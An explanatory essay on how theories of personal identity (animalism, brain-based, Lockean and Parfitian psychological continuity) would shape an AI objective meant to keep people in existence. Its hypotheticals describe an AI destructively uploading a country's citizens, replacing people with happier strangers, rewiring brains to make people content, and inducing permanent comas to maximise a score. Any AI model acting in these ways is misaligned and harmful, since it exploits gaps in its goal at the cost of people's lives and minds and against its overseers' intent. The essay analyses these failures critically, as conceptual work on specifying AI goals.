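# Personal identity criteria in AI goals that protect the continued existence of minds

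## What a goal of keeping minds in existence has to define

In philosophy, personal identity is whatever makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another time. People rarely need a theory of it in daily life. A man who wakes on Tuesday has the body, the brain and nearly all the memories of the man who went to bed on Monday, so he is the same person under the main theories. Those theories give different results once somebody can scan a mind, duplicate it or rebuild it in another material. An AI with that ability and a goal of keeping particular people in existence would need an identity criterion, which is a rule stating when a being at one time is the same person as a being at another time.

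Suppose a government instructs a very capable AI to keep everyone in the country alive. The AI freezes each citizen's brain, slices it and records the neurons and their connections layer by layer. This destroys the brain. From each recording, the AI builds an emulation, a computer model that runs the same internal processes as that person's brain did. Once started, the emulations remember their childhoods and ask after their relatives, and the AI reports that nobody has died.

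Whether the report is true depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing, which the instruction didn't define. If a person lasts only as long as the living human organism, or only as long as enough of the same brain keeps working, the AI has killed everybody in the country. If a person lasts as long as their memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way, and the emulations are accurate, the report is correct. The report could therefore be false even if the AI didn't lie or make any mistake about the brains it scanned. An auditor with full access to the scans and the computers could confirm every physical detail and still not know whether the report was true.

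Asking experts would not help the auditor much, because they disagree. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), David Chalmers calls the view that the emulation is the original person "optimistic" and the view that it is somebody else "pessimistic". He leans toward optimism but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before uploading himself. He also cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which included a question about teletransportation but none about uploading. In teletransportation, an imagined machine destroys a body and assembles an exact duplicate out of new matter. 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives this, and 31% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person dies.

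### Friendly AI and the word "death"

Writers on advanced AI have long listed preventing death among its possible benefits. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a proposal from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however far the systems surpass human ability. One of its short summaries of Friendly behaviour included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Yudkowsky added that he meant this to make sense to fellow humans and not to a machine. Developers have since built AI along quite different lines, but the same problem remains. Human readers take "death" to mean ordinary deaths, while an AI that can upload people needs a definition of which events count as death.

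Yudkowsky considered uploading in his Sysop scenario, in which a superintelligent AI acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and does whatever the inhabitants ask, within certain rules. It would refuse, for instance, to upload and upgrade someone against their will. This rule protects consent, but it doesn't settle whether uploading someone against their will would be more like kidnapping or murder, or whether someone who agreed to be uploaded would survive.

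He also proposed settling some disagreements about what a Friendly AI should do by making the right action depend on factual tests. He imagined a planet where two factions, Dexters and Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a traffic-control AI only has to find out which side produces fewer. The dispute over uploading is different because two people can both want as few deaths as possible, agree about every neuron and every line of code, and still count different numbers of deaths.

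It seems right that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand what we meant well enough to avoid crude failures. If it grasped how people use words, it would know that a photograph of a citizen is not the citizen. Yudkowsky suggested something similar, that humans have internal complexity that lets them judge what is friendly, and that an AI that fully understood this complexity might not need design compromises. Understanding human judgement helps less with destructive uploads, because people disagree about them and some, like Chalmers, have not made up their minds.

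### Particular minds and totals

A mind-preserving objective is a goal that gives value to particular existing minds continuing to exist, beyond the value of there being minds at all. Many goals that sound similar lack this feature. Suppose 1,000 moderately happy people live on an island. In one future, they all live another fifty years. In another, an AI painlessly kills them on the first night and replaces them with 1,000 strangers, who have different memories and characters and live there equally happily for the same fifty years.

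An AI that maximises the number of minds, or their total happiness, has no reason to prefer the first future. If the strangers are slightly happier, the AI that maximises happiness prefers the second. An AI with a mind-preserving goal prefers the first on any of the main identity criteria, since the strangers do not continue the islanders' bodies, brains or memories. Goals about totals need no identity criterion, because an AI pursuing them has to recognise minds, and perhaps measure how well they are doing, but does not have to work out whose minds they are.

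Someone who thinks that only total well-being matters will regard the extra value placed on continuation as a mistake. For that person, the opening case depends only on how happy the emulations are and what else the AI could have done with the computers. Most people do not think this way about their own deaths or their children's, and would consider an equally happy replacement very little compensation. They also want more than continuation. An AI that valued only continuation would keep a person in existence through fifty years of agony, so a sensible designer would make continuation one term of a larger goal.

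### The score and the relation R

That one term can take a simple form:

$$U = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} s(i,t)$$

Here *i* runs over the people who exist when the AI starts work, and *t* runs over the later times at which it checks on them. The score *s(i,t)* is 1 if some being at time *t* stands in relation R to person *i*, and 0 otherwise. Such a being is a continuer of person *i*, meaning that the criterion counts it, at least provisionally, as continuing that person's existence. The sum excludes people born after the start unless the designer adds them.

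Suppose there are three people and the AI checks once a year for ten years. If it leaves them in their bodies, one dies of an illness between the sixth and seventh checks, and the total is 10 + 10 + 6 = 26. If it destructively uploads all three before the first check and keeps the emulations running, the total depends on R. If R is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, the total is 30, so the AI uploads them. If R requires the same living organism, or enough of the same working brain, the total is 0, the lowest possible. AIs using these two definitions have the same formula and the same information about the world, and differ only in R.

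In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit used the name "relation R" for a particular relation that he thought mattered more than identity. Chalmers glosses it as survival. In the formula, R stands for whatever relation the designer chooses, and Parfit's is one candidate.

In a trained AI, R is usually an internal concept of a person still being around, not a definition written in code. The system forms this concept as developers reward and correct its behaviour over many examples. Nearly all of those examples come from a world where a person's body, brain and memory stay together, so training may not settle which of them the concept tracks.

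### Conscious, the same person, or what mattered

This subject requires distinguishing two meanings of "the same". Two new copies of a paperback are qualitatively identical because they are exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical because there are two of them. A woman of fifty is numerically identical to the girl she was at five, since they are one person, although the two are hardly alike. Chalmers applies the distinction to a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. If Chalmers were killed and the twin were spared, Chalmers would be dead, even though something exactly like him would still be alive. When the government in the opening case asked for everyone to stay alive, it presumably wanted the people themselves to survive, not just exact likenesses of them.

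In its report, the AI asks whether each resulting being is conscious, whether it is the same person as the citizen, and whether it preserves what the citizen had reason to care about.

Chalmers distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation and that a silicon system with the right organisation would be conscious. He sides with the functionalists. His main argument imagines replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's consciousness must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced, fade while the person sincerely reports that nothing has changed, or remain. Chalmers finds sudden disappearance incredible and fading nearly as incredible, since fading would require a conscious being to be badly out of touch with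 its own experience. A biological theorist can reply that the reports are little evidence, because the thought experiment guarantees the same behaviour whatever happens to the person's consciousness. The argument also assumes that such devices are possible. It makes functionalism more plausible but doesn't settle the matter. If the biological theorists are right, an AI that tries to preserve people in computers will create only unconscious imitations, whatever theory of memory or character it uses to define identity. An AI with a mind-preserving objective therefore also has to decide whether nonbiological systems can be conscious. What follows assumes that they can, except where stated otherwise.

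A yes there does not carry over to identity, as the twin shows: he is conscious, and he is somebody else.

Identity and what a person had reason to care about can each be present without the other. A man in the last stage of dementia is still the same living organism, and so the same person if that is the criterion of identity, yet little of what he wanted to last may be left. Suppose instead that surgeons divide a person's brain and each half keeps working in its own body. The two resulting people are distinct from each other, so they cannot both be numerically identical to the original person. According to Chalmers, Parfit holds that the original person still bears relation R to both of them, and that this is what matters. In the formula, a designer can set R to an identity criterion or to a relation that preserves what people care about, whether or not it amounts to identity. The two choices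 will sometimes lead to different recommendations.

### What an AI might do to a mind

Five operations produce nearly all the hard cases.

- Uploading means recording a brain's structure and running an emulation built from the record. A destructive upload destroys the brain in the process, and a nondestructive one leaves it working. If the AI keeps the record and never runs it, it has a stored scan.
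- Editing means deliberately changing a mind's memories, desires or character. Yudkowsky noted an early version of the danger: an AI whose highest goal is to find goals that satisfy humans as much as possible could take a short cut by altering human brains until they are satisfied.
- Copying means making a further being with the same mental organisation while the earlier one carries on. When one person has two or more continuers at the same time, the result is branching, also known as fission.
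- Merging means combining two or more minds into a single being with memories or traits from each.
- Gradual replacement means exchanging parts of a working brain for artificial parts a few at a time. In the version Chalmers describes, tiny robots each learn to simulate one neuron and then take its place.

The operations overlap. A nondestructive upload is also a copy, for example, and an AI could edit an emulation before starting it.

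Uploading requires an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would draw on the memory trace or report that there is none. An AI that filled the country with diary models would have a far weaker claim to have kept anyone alive than the AI in the opening case.

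Nobody can yet upload a human being. Zanichelli and colleagues find meaningful progress toward whole-brain emulation only in small organisms such as worms, flies and larval fish. To map a brain synapse by synapse, researchers must preserve and slice it after death, and the largest piece of human brain they have imaged at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. They wrote that modelling the 86 billion neurons in a human brain remains out of reach.

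People already disagree about what counts as an upload, even for flies. In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, seemingly confirmed on X that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a brain emulation non-profit, disputes the claim. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the virtual fly runs on simplified neurons, largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, and depends on links between brain and body that the team chose by hand. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strengths and delays. He said of a later wave of fly demonstrations that "we have not uploaded flies".

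## Bodily and brain continuity

The AI that uploaded a country's citizens killed them all if survival requires either the same living organism or enough of the same working brain. Philosophers have defended both identity criteria, which give different answers when a brain is separated from the rest of its body.

### Organisms and brains as relation R

Animalism is the view that human persons are human organisms. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) takes this to be numerical identity, so a woman sitting in a chair and the human animal sitting in it are one thing, not two things in the same place. It does not follow that every person is an animal, since a god or a robot might be a person too. Not every human animal is a person, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), most animalists treat being a person as a phase, like being a teenager. A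 human animal enters the phase when it becomes rational and self-conscious, at around age two, and can leave it without ceasing to exist.

Animalists disagree about what an animal needs in order to persist. Organic animalists, including Olson, require its life processes to continue, such as metabolism, breathing and circulation, so death ends its existence. Somatic animalists require only that its parts keep enough of the structure that made them fit for life, so a fairly intact corpse is still the person. If an AI's objective used the somatic version, *s(i,t)* would be 1 whenever person *i*'s body kept enough of that structure, and the AI could achieve the maximum score by embalming everyone. From here on, animalism means the organic version, where *s(i,t)* is 1 if some being at time *t* continues the life processes of person *i*.

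The brain-based view starts from the idea that nobody could exist without the capacity for consciousness. McMahan (1995), in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, argues that each of us is essentially a mind, and that we can trace a mind only through the brain that sustains it. He places memories, beliefs and desires in the cerebral hemispheres, the large upper part of the brain, and compares the reticular formation, a system mostly in the brain stem, to an on-off switch. A patient with a damaged reticular formation may fall into a coma that doctors cannot reverse, but on his account the mind still exists, because repairing the damage would revive it. He holds that if an injury destroys the hemispheres and surgeons replace them with perfect duplicates, the patient who wakes up is a different person.

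McMahan's criterion is therefore that enough of the hemispheres survive to generate consciousness, given working support systems. He also rules out branching, so nobody survives having their two hemispheres put into separate heads. He later developed this into the embodied mind account, which McGee (2016) quotes as requiring "physical and minimal functional continuity of the brain". As a version of R, it makes *s(i,t)* equal to 1 if exactly one being at time *t* has enough of person *i*'s own hemispheres, in a condition that could still support consciousness.

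### The thinking-animal argument

Olson's main argument for animalism needs only one person in a chair. Call her Ruth.

1. There is a human animal sitting in Ruth's chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. Ruth is the only thinking being sitting there.

So Ruth is that animal. If *H* means "is a human animal", *C* "is sitting in the chair" and *T* "is thinking", and *r* is Ruth, the argument has this form:

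$$\exists x\,(Hx \wedge Cx),\quad \forall x\,((Hx \wedge Cx)\to Tx),\quad \forall x\,((Tx \wedge Cx)\to x=r)\ \vdash\ \exists x\,(Hx \wedge x=r)$$

It is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Rejecting the first premise means denying that there are any organisms. Some philosophers have done so, for example by holding that nothing can survive gaining or losing a part. Few modern opponents of animalism follow them, partly because the same reasoning would also rule out most other things that Ruth could be.

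Sydney Shoemaker rejects the second. He thinks the animal constitutes Ruth in the way that a piece of marble constitutes a statue: they share a location and all their matter, but are distinct because one could outlast the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning, a mental state such as an intention has a characteristic causal role, and the effects in that role must occur in the being that has the state. If surgeons moved Ruth's cerebrum (her two cerebral hemispheres) into another head, her intentions would produce actions in that body. The thinker must therefore be something that would go with the cerebrum. Since no animal would, Shoemaker concludes that no animal can think.

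Olson finds it very hard to believe that the animal in the chair can't think, since it has a healthy brain, a long education and the right evolutionary history. If it can't think, neither can a dog. Olson wants his opponents to explain what stops an animal from thinking. Shoemaker offers an explanation, but it depends on the claim that mental effects must always stay within one being. An animalist can reply that they normally do and that a cerebrum transplant would be the exception.

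Lynne Baker also thinks that the animal constitutes Ruth, but she rejects the third premise. On her account, the animal has basic mental capacities such as feeling pain. Ruth has these derivatively, that is, only because she shares a location with something that would have them anyway. Ruth has the ability to think of oneself as oneself in her own right, and the animal has it derivatively. Similarly, a statue of an ogre is three metres tall because the marble is, while the marble is ugly because the statue is.

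Olson objects that views of this kind put two thinkers in Ruth's chair, a person and an animal, with the same thoughts. If Ruth believes she is the person and not the animal, the animal believes the same for the same reasons and is wrong. Ruth therefore can't tell which of the two she is. The animal also fits John Locke's classic definition of a person, a thinking being that can consider itself as itself. If the animal is a person, then some people do not persist through psychological continuity, and the main reason for rejecting animalism disappears. If it isn't, then being rational and self-conscious is not enough to make something a person, and Olson thinks personhood would lose its moral significance.

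Harold Noonan replies that "I" refers only to persons, so when the animal thinks "I am a person", the thought is about Ruth and is true. In *Thinking Animals and Epistemology* (2009), Brueckner and Buford argue that Olson relies on an implausible premise about knowledge. These replies might explain how Ruth can know which thinker she is, but they still leave two thinkers in her chair.

The thinking-animal argument is weaker against the brain-based view. If one replaces "human animal" with "human head" throughout, the same reasoning proves that Ruth is a head. In a passage McGee quotes, McMahan holds that an organism is conscious only because it has a conscious part, and that we are that part. *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* finds this odd. Suppose someone could make a living animal the size of a brain and later add a head, neck and trunk. The small animal would surely think in its own right,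 and it is hard to see why it would stop once it had a trunk. Still, Ruth's brain does her thinking in a way that her legs do not. A brain theorist can explain why the animal seems to think without adding a second, equally good thinker made of exactly the same matter, so the argument is stronger against Shoemaker and Baker than against McMahan.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine what a designer should choose for R. Olson accepts that being an animal leaves open what an animal needs to persist. He reaches his view of persistence by arguing that mental continuity can't be necessary, since human animals begin as embryos without minds and may end up permanently unconscious. A designer could agree with all of this and still set R to something other than identity.

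### Two descriptions of one procedure

Both physical views imply that someone could survive a complete change of memories and character. Williams (1970) examined this idea in *The Self and the Future* by describing one procedure in two ways.

In the first description, two people, A and B, enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. The person in A's body then has B's memories and character, and the person in B's body has A's. Before the swap, the experimenter says he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and asks A and B to choose selfishly who gets what. Suppose A chooses for the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim will remember making A's choice and complain that the experimenter ignored it. It seems natural to say that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A chose wisely but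 was unlucky.

In the second description, a captor tells a man that he will torture him tomorrow, and that by then the man will have forgotten the warning. He then adds that the man will have forgotten everything else too, and will have false memories of a different past, taken from the brain of another living person. None of this would comfort the man, who would expect to go mad and then be tortured. This is the same procedure as in the first description, but with only what happens to A described.

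The obvious objection is that the captor leaves out the crucial fact that A will be in the other body. Williams answers with a series of six cases. In each one, A learns in advance what will happen, and torture follows.

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes somewhat.
3. A's character changes and he acquires fictitious memories.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
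5. The machine takes them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The machine also gives A's character and memories to B.

A clearly has reason to fear the torture in the first case. The next few cases change how confused he will be and where the confusion comes from, and it is difficult to see why either should remove the fear. The same things happen to A's body and brain in the fifth and sixth cases, so it would be strange if something done to B meant that A no longer had to worry. Someone who thinks that A moves into B's body in the sixth case has to say that A did not exist at the end of the fifth, and explain when he stopped existing. Williams doesn't think it helps to call some of the cases borderline, because if someone tells A that there is no answer to whether the future pain will be his, he can't fit this into what he expects to feel.

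Williams found that thinking about oneself from the inside favours the body, while looking at someone from the outside favours memory and character, the reverse of what people often assume. Ninan (2021) says in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that much of the later discussion concerns how to interpret this. Williams leaned toward the second description. If he were A and choosing selfishly, he would send the pain to the person in B's body, although he called this choice "risky". He thought the first description might be convincing only because the experimenter had arranged things so neatly. The experimenter could just as easily have stopped at the fifth case or produced two people with A's memories.

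The machine leaves each brain in its own skull, so animalists and brain theorists will both say that A stays in A's body. Williams's argument supports them less than it seems to. He chose physical pain because it depends so little on character and belief. Other fears depend on them much more. A man who is terrified of heights, for example, has less reason to dread being on a mountain if he will have lost his terror by the time he gets there. Williams also says that A would have a second reason for horror, the change to his mind. The case is some evidence that A is the one who will be hurt, but it gives no reason to think that an AI that did this to him would have preserved what he cared about. An AI that polled people about such a procedure could probably also get whichever answer it wanted by choosing how to describe the procedure.

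### Transplants, lost consciousness and overwritten minds

Suppose surgeons move Ruth's cerebrum into a body that has lost its own cerebrum. They leave her lower brain in place, and her old body goes on breathing. The patient who wakes up has Ruth's memories and believes she is Ruth. McMahan would agree with her. Olson, an animalist, would say that Ruth is the unconscious animal left behind, because the surgeons have moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant. Animalism also implies that Ruth would have no selfish reason to choose this operation over annihilation.

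Olson acknowledges that most people familiar with these stories think Ruth would go with her cerebrum. He suggests they are confusing good evidence of identity with identity itself. In real life, someone who has Ruth's mind is certain to be Ruth, because nobody has ever transplanted a cerebrum. He adds that mental continuity would not guarantee identity if surgeons divided a brain between two heads, and that the single transplant might be another exception.

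This is a reasonable explanation of the intuition, but it doesn't solve the remnant-person problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Mark Johnston. Halfway through the operation, the cerebrum is on a support machine and still thinking, so it seems to be a person. According to animalism, it is not Ruth. It also can't have been a person before the operation, or there would have been two people in her chair. The surgeons must have created a new person just by cutting tissue away, and they will destroy that person when they attach the cerebrum to another body. This is hard to accept even for someone who has no strong feelings about who wakes up.

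Common sense fits animalism better in the case of a permanently unconscious patient. Suppose that an accident has destroyed a man's cerebrum but his brain stem still keeps him breathing. In a later paper, McMahan says that in such cases the conscious subject has died and the organism remains alive. Olson points out that relatives may conclude that the man's life no longer has any value, but they don't usually think that he has gone and that something else is in the bed. Olson is probably right about what they believe, but their doubts about the value of keeping the man alive are a reason not to use animalism in a goal meant to preserve minds.

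McMahan and some other brain theorists disagree about whether a person would survive if an AI overwrote their memories and character but left their brain intact. Michael Green and Daniel Wikler think a person survives only if the brain processes that normally underlie psychological continuity survive too. They hold that if someone "unwired" a person's brain thoroughly enough, that person would no longer exist, even if the brain remained conscious. McMahan objects that the same would then be true of people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. He argues that someone in the early stages would be rational to be afraid if they learned that their body would suffer terrible pain after nearly all their memories had gone. He also finds it implausible that a new conscious subject appears in the patient's head when enough of the old connections have broken down.

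McMahan therefore requires certain mental capacities to survive in the brain, but not any particular memories or traits. Alzheimer's disease is an imperfect comparison to overwriting, because it destroys a character without replacing it. Under both McMahan's criterion and animalism, though, the person still exists in either case.

### What each score would let an AI do

The following table gives the score for one citizen at the AI's next check, depending on what the AI has done to them.

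| What the AI has done | R is the same living organism | R is enough of the same brain |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the brain to scan it, let the body die and started an emulation | 0 | 0 |
| Scanned and destroyed only the cerebrum, started an emulation and kept the body alive | 1 | 0 |
| Kept the brain alive in a tank and let the rest of the body die | 0 | 1 |
| Put the citizen in a permanent coma with the hemispheres intact | 1 | 1 |
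| Overwritten the citizen's memories and character in a healthy brain | 1 | 1 |

An emulation does not count as the original person's survival under either a bodily or a brain criterion. But animalism, which holds that a person is a living human organism, rules out destructive uploading only when the body dies. An AI with an animalist goal could therefore destroy the cerebrum without penalty if it kept the body alive.

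This makes animalism a poor fit for a mind-preserving objective. Suppose two patients need the same machine, which would keep a permanently unconscious man alive for another twenty years or a conscious woman alive for another five. If the AI checks who is alive once a year, giving the machine to the man adds 20 to the animalist score and giving it to the woman adds 5, so the AI chooses the man. Conscious people also take risks that unconscious people don't, such as driving, fighting and refusing medicine. If unconscious bodies on life support lasted longer on average, the AI would have a reason to make everyone permanently unconscious.

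Animalism might also give the AI the wrong list of people from the start. In a rare form of conjoined twinning called dicephalus, two heads share a single torso. McMahan argues that such twins are two people but only one animal. If he is right, an AI that counts organisms would record them as one person.

With the brain-based R, the woman gets the machine, because the man's score is 0 whatever the AI does. An AI that destroyed people's cerebrums would also lose all its points. But on McMahan's account the hemispheres only have to be capable of supporting consciousness if everything else works, and this is true of someone in a coma that nobody ever intends to end. A designer who wanted citizens to have conscious lives would have to require that separately.

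The brain-based R doesn't protect people's characters either. If another part of the AI's goal rewarded it for having contented citizens, it could take the shortcut of altering their brains, as Yudkowsky warned. It could replace a grieving widow's memories with those of a cheerful stranger and record no loss of existence. The designer could forbid editing without consent, but that rule would protect her character without any help from the identity criterion.

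### Why a designer might still choose a physical criterion

The best argument for a physical criterion is that an AI would find it hard to satisfy with a substitute. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate their memories, and an auditor may not be able to tell how much of a person an emulation has captured. But Ruth has only one brain, and an AI can't manufacture another. An inspector could track her brain over time without relying on anyone's claimed memories. The brain-based R would also limit the damage if the AI wrongly believed that computers were conscious, because it would have had no reason to replace people's brains with computers. These advantages apply mostly to the brain-based view, since under animalism a living body with no mind is an acceptable substitute.

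These reasons for putting the criterion into an AI's goal are not evidence that it is the correct account of identity. If people can survive uploading, an AI with a brain-based goal would let a dying woman die when it could have saved her by uploading her, because its goal would not count the upload as her survival.

Physical criteria also resemble the way doctors recognise death. They examine the patient's body, and would not declare someone alive because a computer held their memories. McMahan describes how medicine moved from checking the heart and lungs to checking the brain, after machines could keep a heart beating in someone who would never regain consciousness. A Harvard Medical School committee published an influential report on the subject in 1968. McMahan writes that by 1995 the dominant standard was the death of the whole brain, or in Britain the death of the brain stem.

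The resemblance is imperfect, and McMahan calls the whole-brain standard "an unstable compromise". Doctors have sometimes ventilated the bodies of brain-dead pregnant women for months so that the fetus could mature. The standard classes these women as dead, although McMahan thinks their organisms were plainly still functioning. It classes a permanently unconscious man with a working brain stem as alive, although on McMahan's view the man himself no longer exists. The cost of intensive care and the need for organs to transplant added to the pressure to adopt the standard. Doctors developed it for patients who had no possible continuer outside their own bodies, so it is weak evidence about uploads.

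How much people want to keep their own bodies may also depend on the alternative. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, reports that most of the students and friends he asked would not step into a teletransporter. He also describes a case in which someone will have a massive stroke within twelve hours and lose many of their memories and much of their intelligence. Aliens can make a perfect replica with healthy arteries, but they will let only the original or the replica survive. On both the bodily and brain views, choosing the replica means choosing to die. Most of the people Walker asked about this case preferred that the replica survive. His polls were small and informal, and some of those people may have cared more about their memories and abilities than about whether the replica would be them. If so, an AI that put protecting their brains above everything else would give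 them the outcome they wanted less.

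## Psychological continuity, uploads and stored scans

If an AI's goal defines a person's survival by her brain, the AI can replace her memories with a stranger's without penalty, but it gets no credit if it moves her memories into a computer. People who think this is backwards will want a criterion that follows the mind instead of the brain. Philosophers have proposed such criteria since the seventeenth century, and their revisions affect what an AI could do with a mind.

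### From single memories to overlapping chains

John Locke tied identity to consciousness, writing in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that however far back someone's consciousness can reach to a past action or thought, "so far reaches the identity of that person". On the usual reading, a woman is the person who robbed an orchard if she can remember robbing it. Locke was concerned with reward and punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, people can consider future rewards and punishments when they plan because they think of themselves as persisting over time.

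Suppose a designer uses memory alone for R, so that *s(i,t)* is 1 if some being at time *t* remembers an experience that person *i* had on the day the AI started work. A girl who is six on that day may remember nothing of it at seventy, and the AI would record her as dead although she is still alive. It could avoid this by drilling every citizen, for life, on what they ate for breakfast that day. Derek Parfit makes the same objection over a shorter interval in *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He can't remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he obviously did.

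Thomas Reid showed in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) that Locke's rule also contradicts itself. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be a brave officer who captures an enemy flag, and later a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. Locke's rule then gives these results:

$$\text{boy}=\text{officer},\qquad \text{officer}=\text{general},\qquad \text{boy}\neq\text{general}$$

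These claims can't all be true, because identity is transitive. If the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, the boy is the general. The usual fix is to allow indirect links. *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a set of lecture slides, compares this to the way "ancestor" extends "parent". On this view, the general is the same person as the boy because he remembers being someone who remembered the flogging, even though he doesn't remember it himself.

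Reid's second objection was that memory lets people know their own past but does not make them the same person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains. Indirect links don't answer this objection. Parfit responds partly by relying less on memory. He also counts other direct connections, such as the one between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, a desire or a trait. A person could then survive complete amnesia.

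Parfit defines psychological connectedness as "the holding of particular direct psychological connections", and it comes in degrees. He defines psychological continuity as "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness". Connectedness is strong when there are enough direct connections. Parfit doesn't think anyone can say precisely how many are enough, but he claims that someone keeps enough from one day to the next if they keep at least half as many as almost everybody ordinarily does.

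Call that ordinary daily number *N*, and let *c(d, d+1)* be the number of direct connections between someone on day *d* and on the day after. A person's mind is continuous from day *a* to day *b* if

$$c(d,d+1)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}N\quad\text{for every day } d \text{ from } a \text{ to } b-1.$$

If *N* were 4,000 and an AI altered a man overnight, he would still exist with 2,500 connections left but not with 1,500, even if his brain were healthy. Unlike strong connectedness, continuity is transitive, so it avoids Reid's contradiction. The general can be continuous with the boy even though he may have very few direct connections to him.

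The word "strong" matters because Parfit's earlier definition (1973) described continuity as a chain of direct relations without saying how strong each link had to be. Taken literally, that definition would let an AI wipe nearly everything from a mind each night, as long as one memory from each day survived into the next.

Defining identity by memory also risks circularity. If remembering an experience means remembering one's own experience, memory presupposes the identity it is supposed to explain. Parfit avoids this with quasi-memory, an accurate apparent memory caused in the right way by an earlier experience, whoever had that experience. A programmer would need a similar concept. Otherwise, to check whether an emulation really remembers a citizen's wedding, an AI would first have to find out whether the emulation is the citizen.

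### Which causes count

Parfit's full Psychological Criterion makes a person today the same as some past person if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. He adds that identity consists in nothing more than such facts. As a score, this is

$$s(i,t)=1\iff \text{continuity}\ \wedge\ \text{right kind of cause}\ \wedge\ \text{no branching}.$$

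Derek Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological criterion of personal identity. The Narrow version requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, the Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest version accepts any cause.

One of his examples shows why the cause of an apparent memory matters. A climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but people never remember the last few moments before being knocked out. It comes from his companion's story, so it isn't a memory in the ordinary sense.

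Suppose the AI destroys a citizen's brain to scan it and starts one accurate emulation. The emulation has the citizen's memories, intentions and character, so there is psychological continuity, and there is no branching because only one emulation exists. Whether the citizen has survived therefore depends entirely on the cause of that continuity. The table gives the scores for two equally accurate emulations, one from a scanner that nearly always works and one from a scanner that usually fails.

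| Cause that R requires | Reliable scanner | Scanner that usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cause (Narrow) | 0 | 0 |
| Any reliable cause (Wide) | 1 | 0 |
| Any cause (Widest) | 1 | 1 |

The Narrow version gives the same result as the brain-based view because a working brain is part of the normal cause of memory. But it requires more than a surviving brain. Parfit says that on this version, character is not continuous if direct tampering with the brain produces radical and unwanted changes. A designer who wanted to stop an AI from uploading the widow or overwriting her could choose the Narrow version.

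This may also explain some of the disagreement among philosophers. In the survey that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of identity and 17% toward a biological one. Among those with a psychological view, 67% thought that people survive teletransportation and 22% thought that they die. The 22% may be consistent, because a psychological theorist who requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause should say that the traveller dies.

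Parfit thinks the cause of psychological continuity hardly matters. He imagines artificial eyes that send the optic nerve the same signals as natural ones. Using them would be just as good as seeing, even if real seeing requires the normal cause. Similarly, if the person who steps out of a teletransporter is not the traveller, that is only because there was no physical continuity and so the psychological continuity had an abnormal cause. On Parfit's view, there is no further fact about whether the traveller died. He concludes that it would be irrational to care a great deal about the missing physical continuity or the abnormal cause, though he allows a mild preference for keeping one's own brain, like the wish to keep a particular wedding ring.

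The comparison with eyes is less convincing than it looks, because people want sight mostly for what it gives them, so a device that gives them the same thing is a good replacement. The two sides disagree about whether people want their own survival only for what it gives them. Parfit's argument also depends on his claim that identity consists in nothing beyond the physical and psychological facts, and 12% of the surveyed philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that it involves a further fact. Someone who rejects a further fact could also agree that a teletransporter changes only the cause of psychological continuity, and still care very much about that change.

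Walker tries to weaken this attachment by imagining that scientists discover ancient aliens have been replacing everyone's body with an exact duplicate each night, to protect people from deadly radiation. If survival requires bodily continuity, everyone alive came into existence last night. Walker thinks that hardly anyone would believe this, or tell their children that they belonged to someone else. He is surely right that people would carry on as before, but they would have little choice. A woman could look after the children because they needed her and still be horrified that their mother had been replaced.

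Walker also argues from law. If courts treated a replica as a new person, a murderer who believed in psychological continuity could kill his enemy, step into a replicator and escape punishment. This is a good reason for courts to hold replicas responsible, but they could do so without settling whether the murderer had survived, much as they can make an heir pay a dead man's debts.

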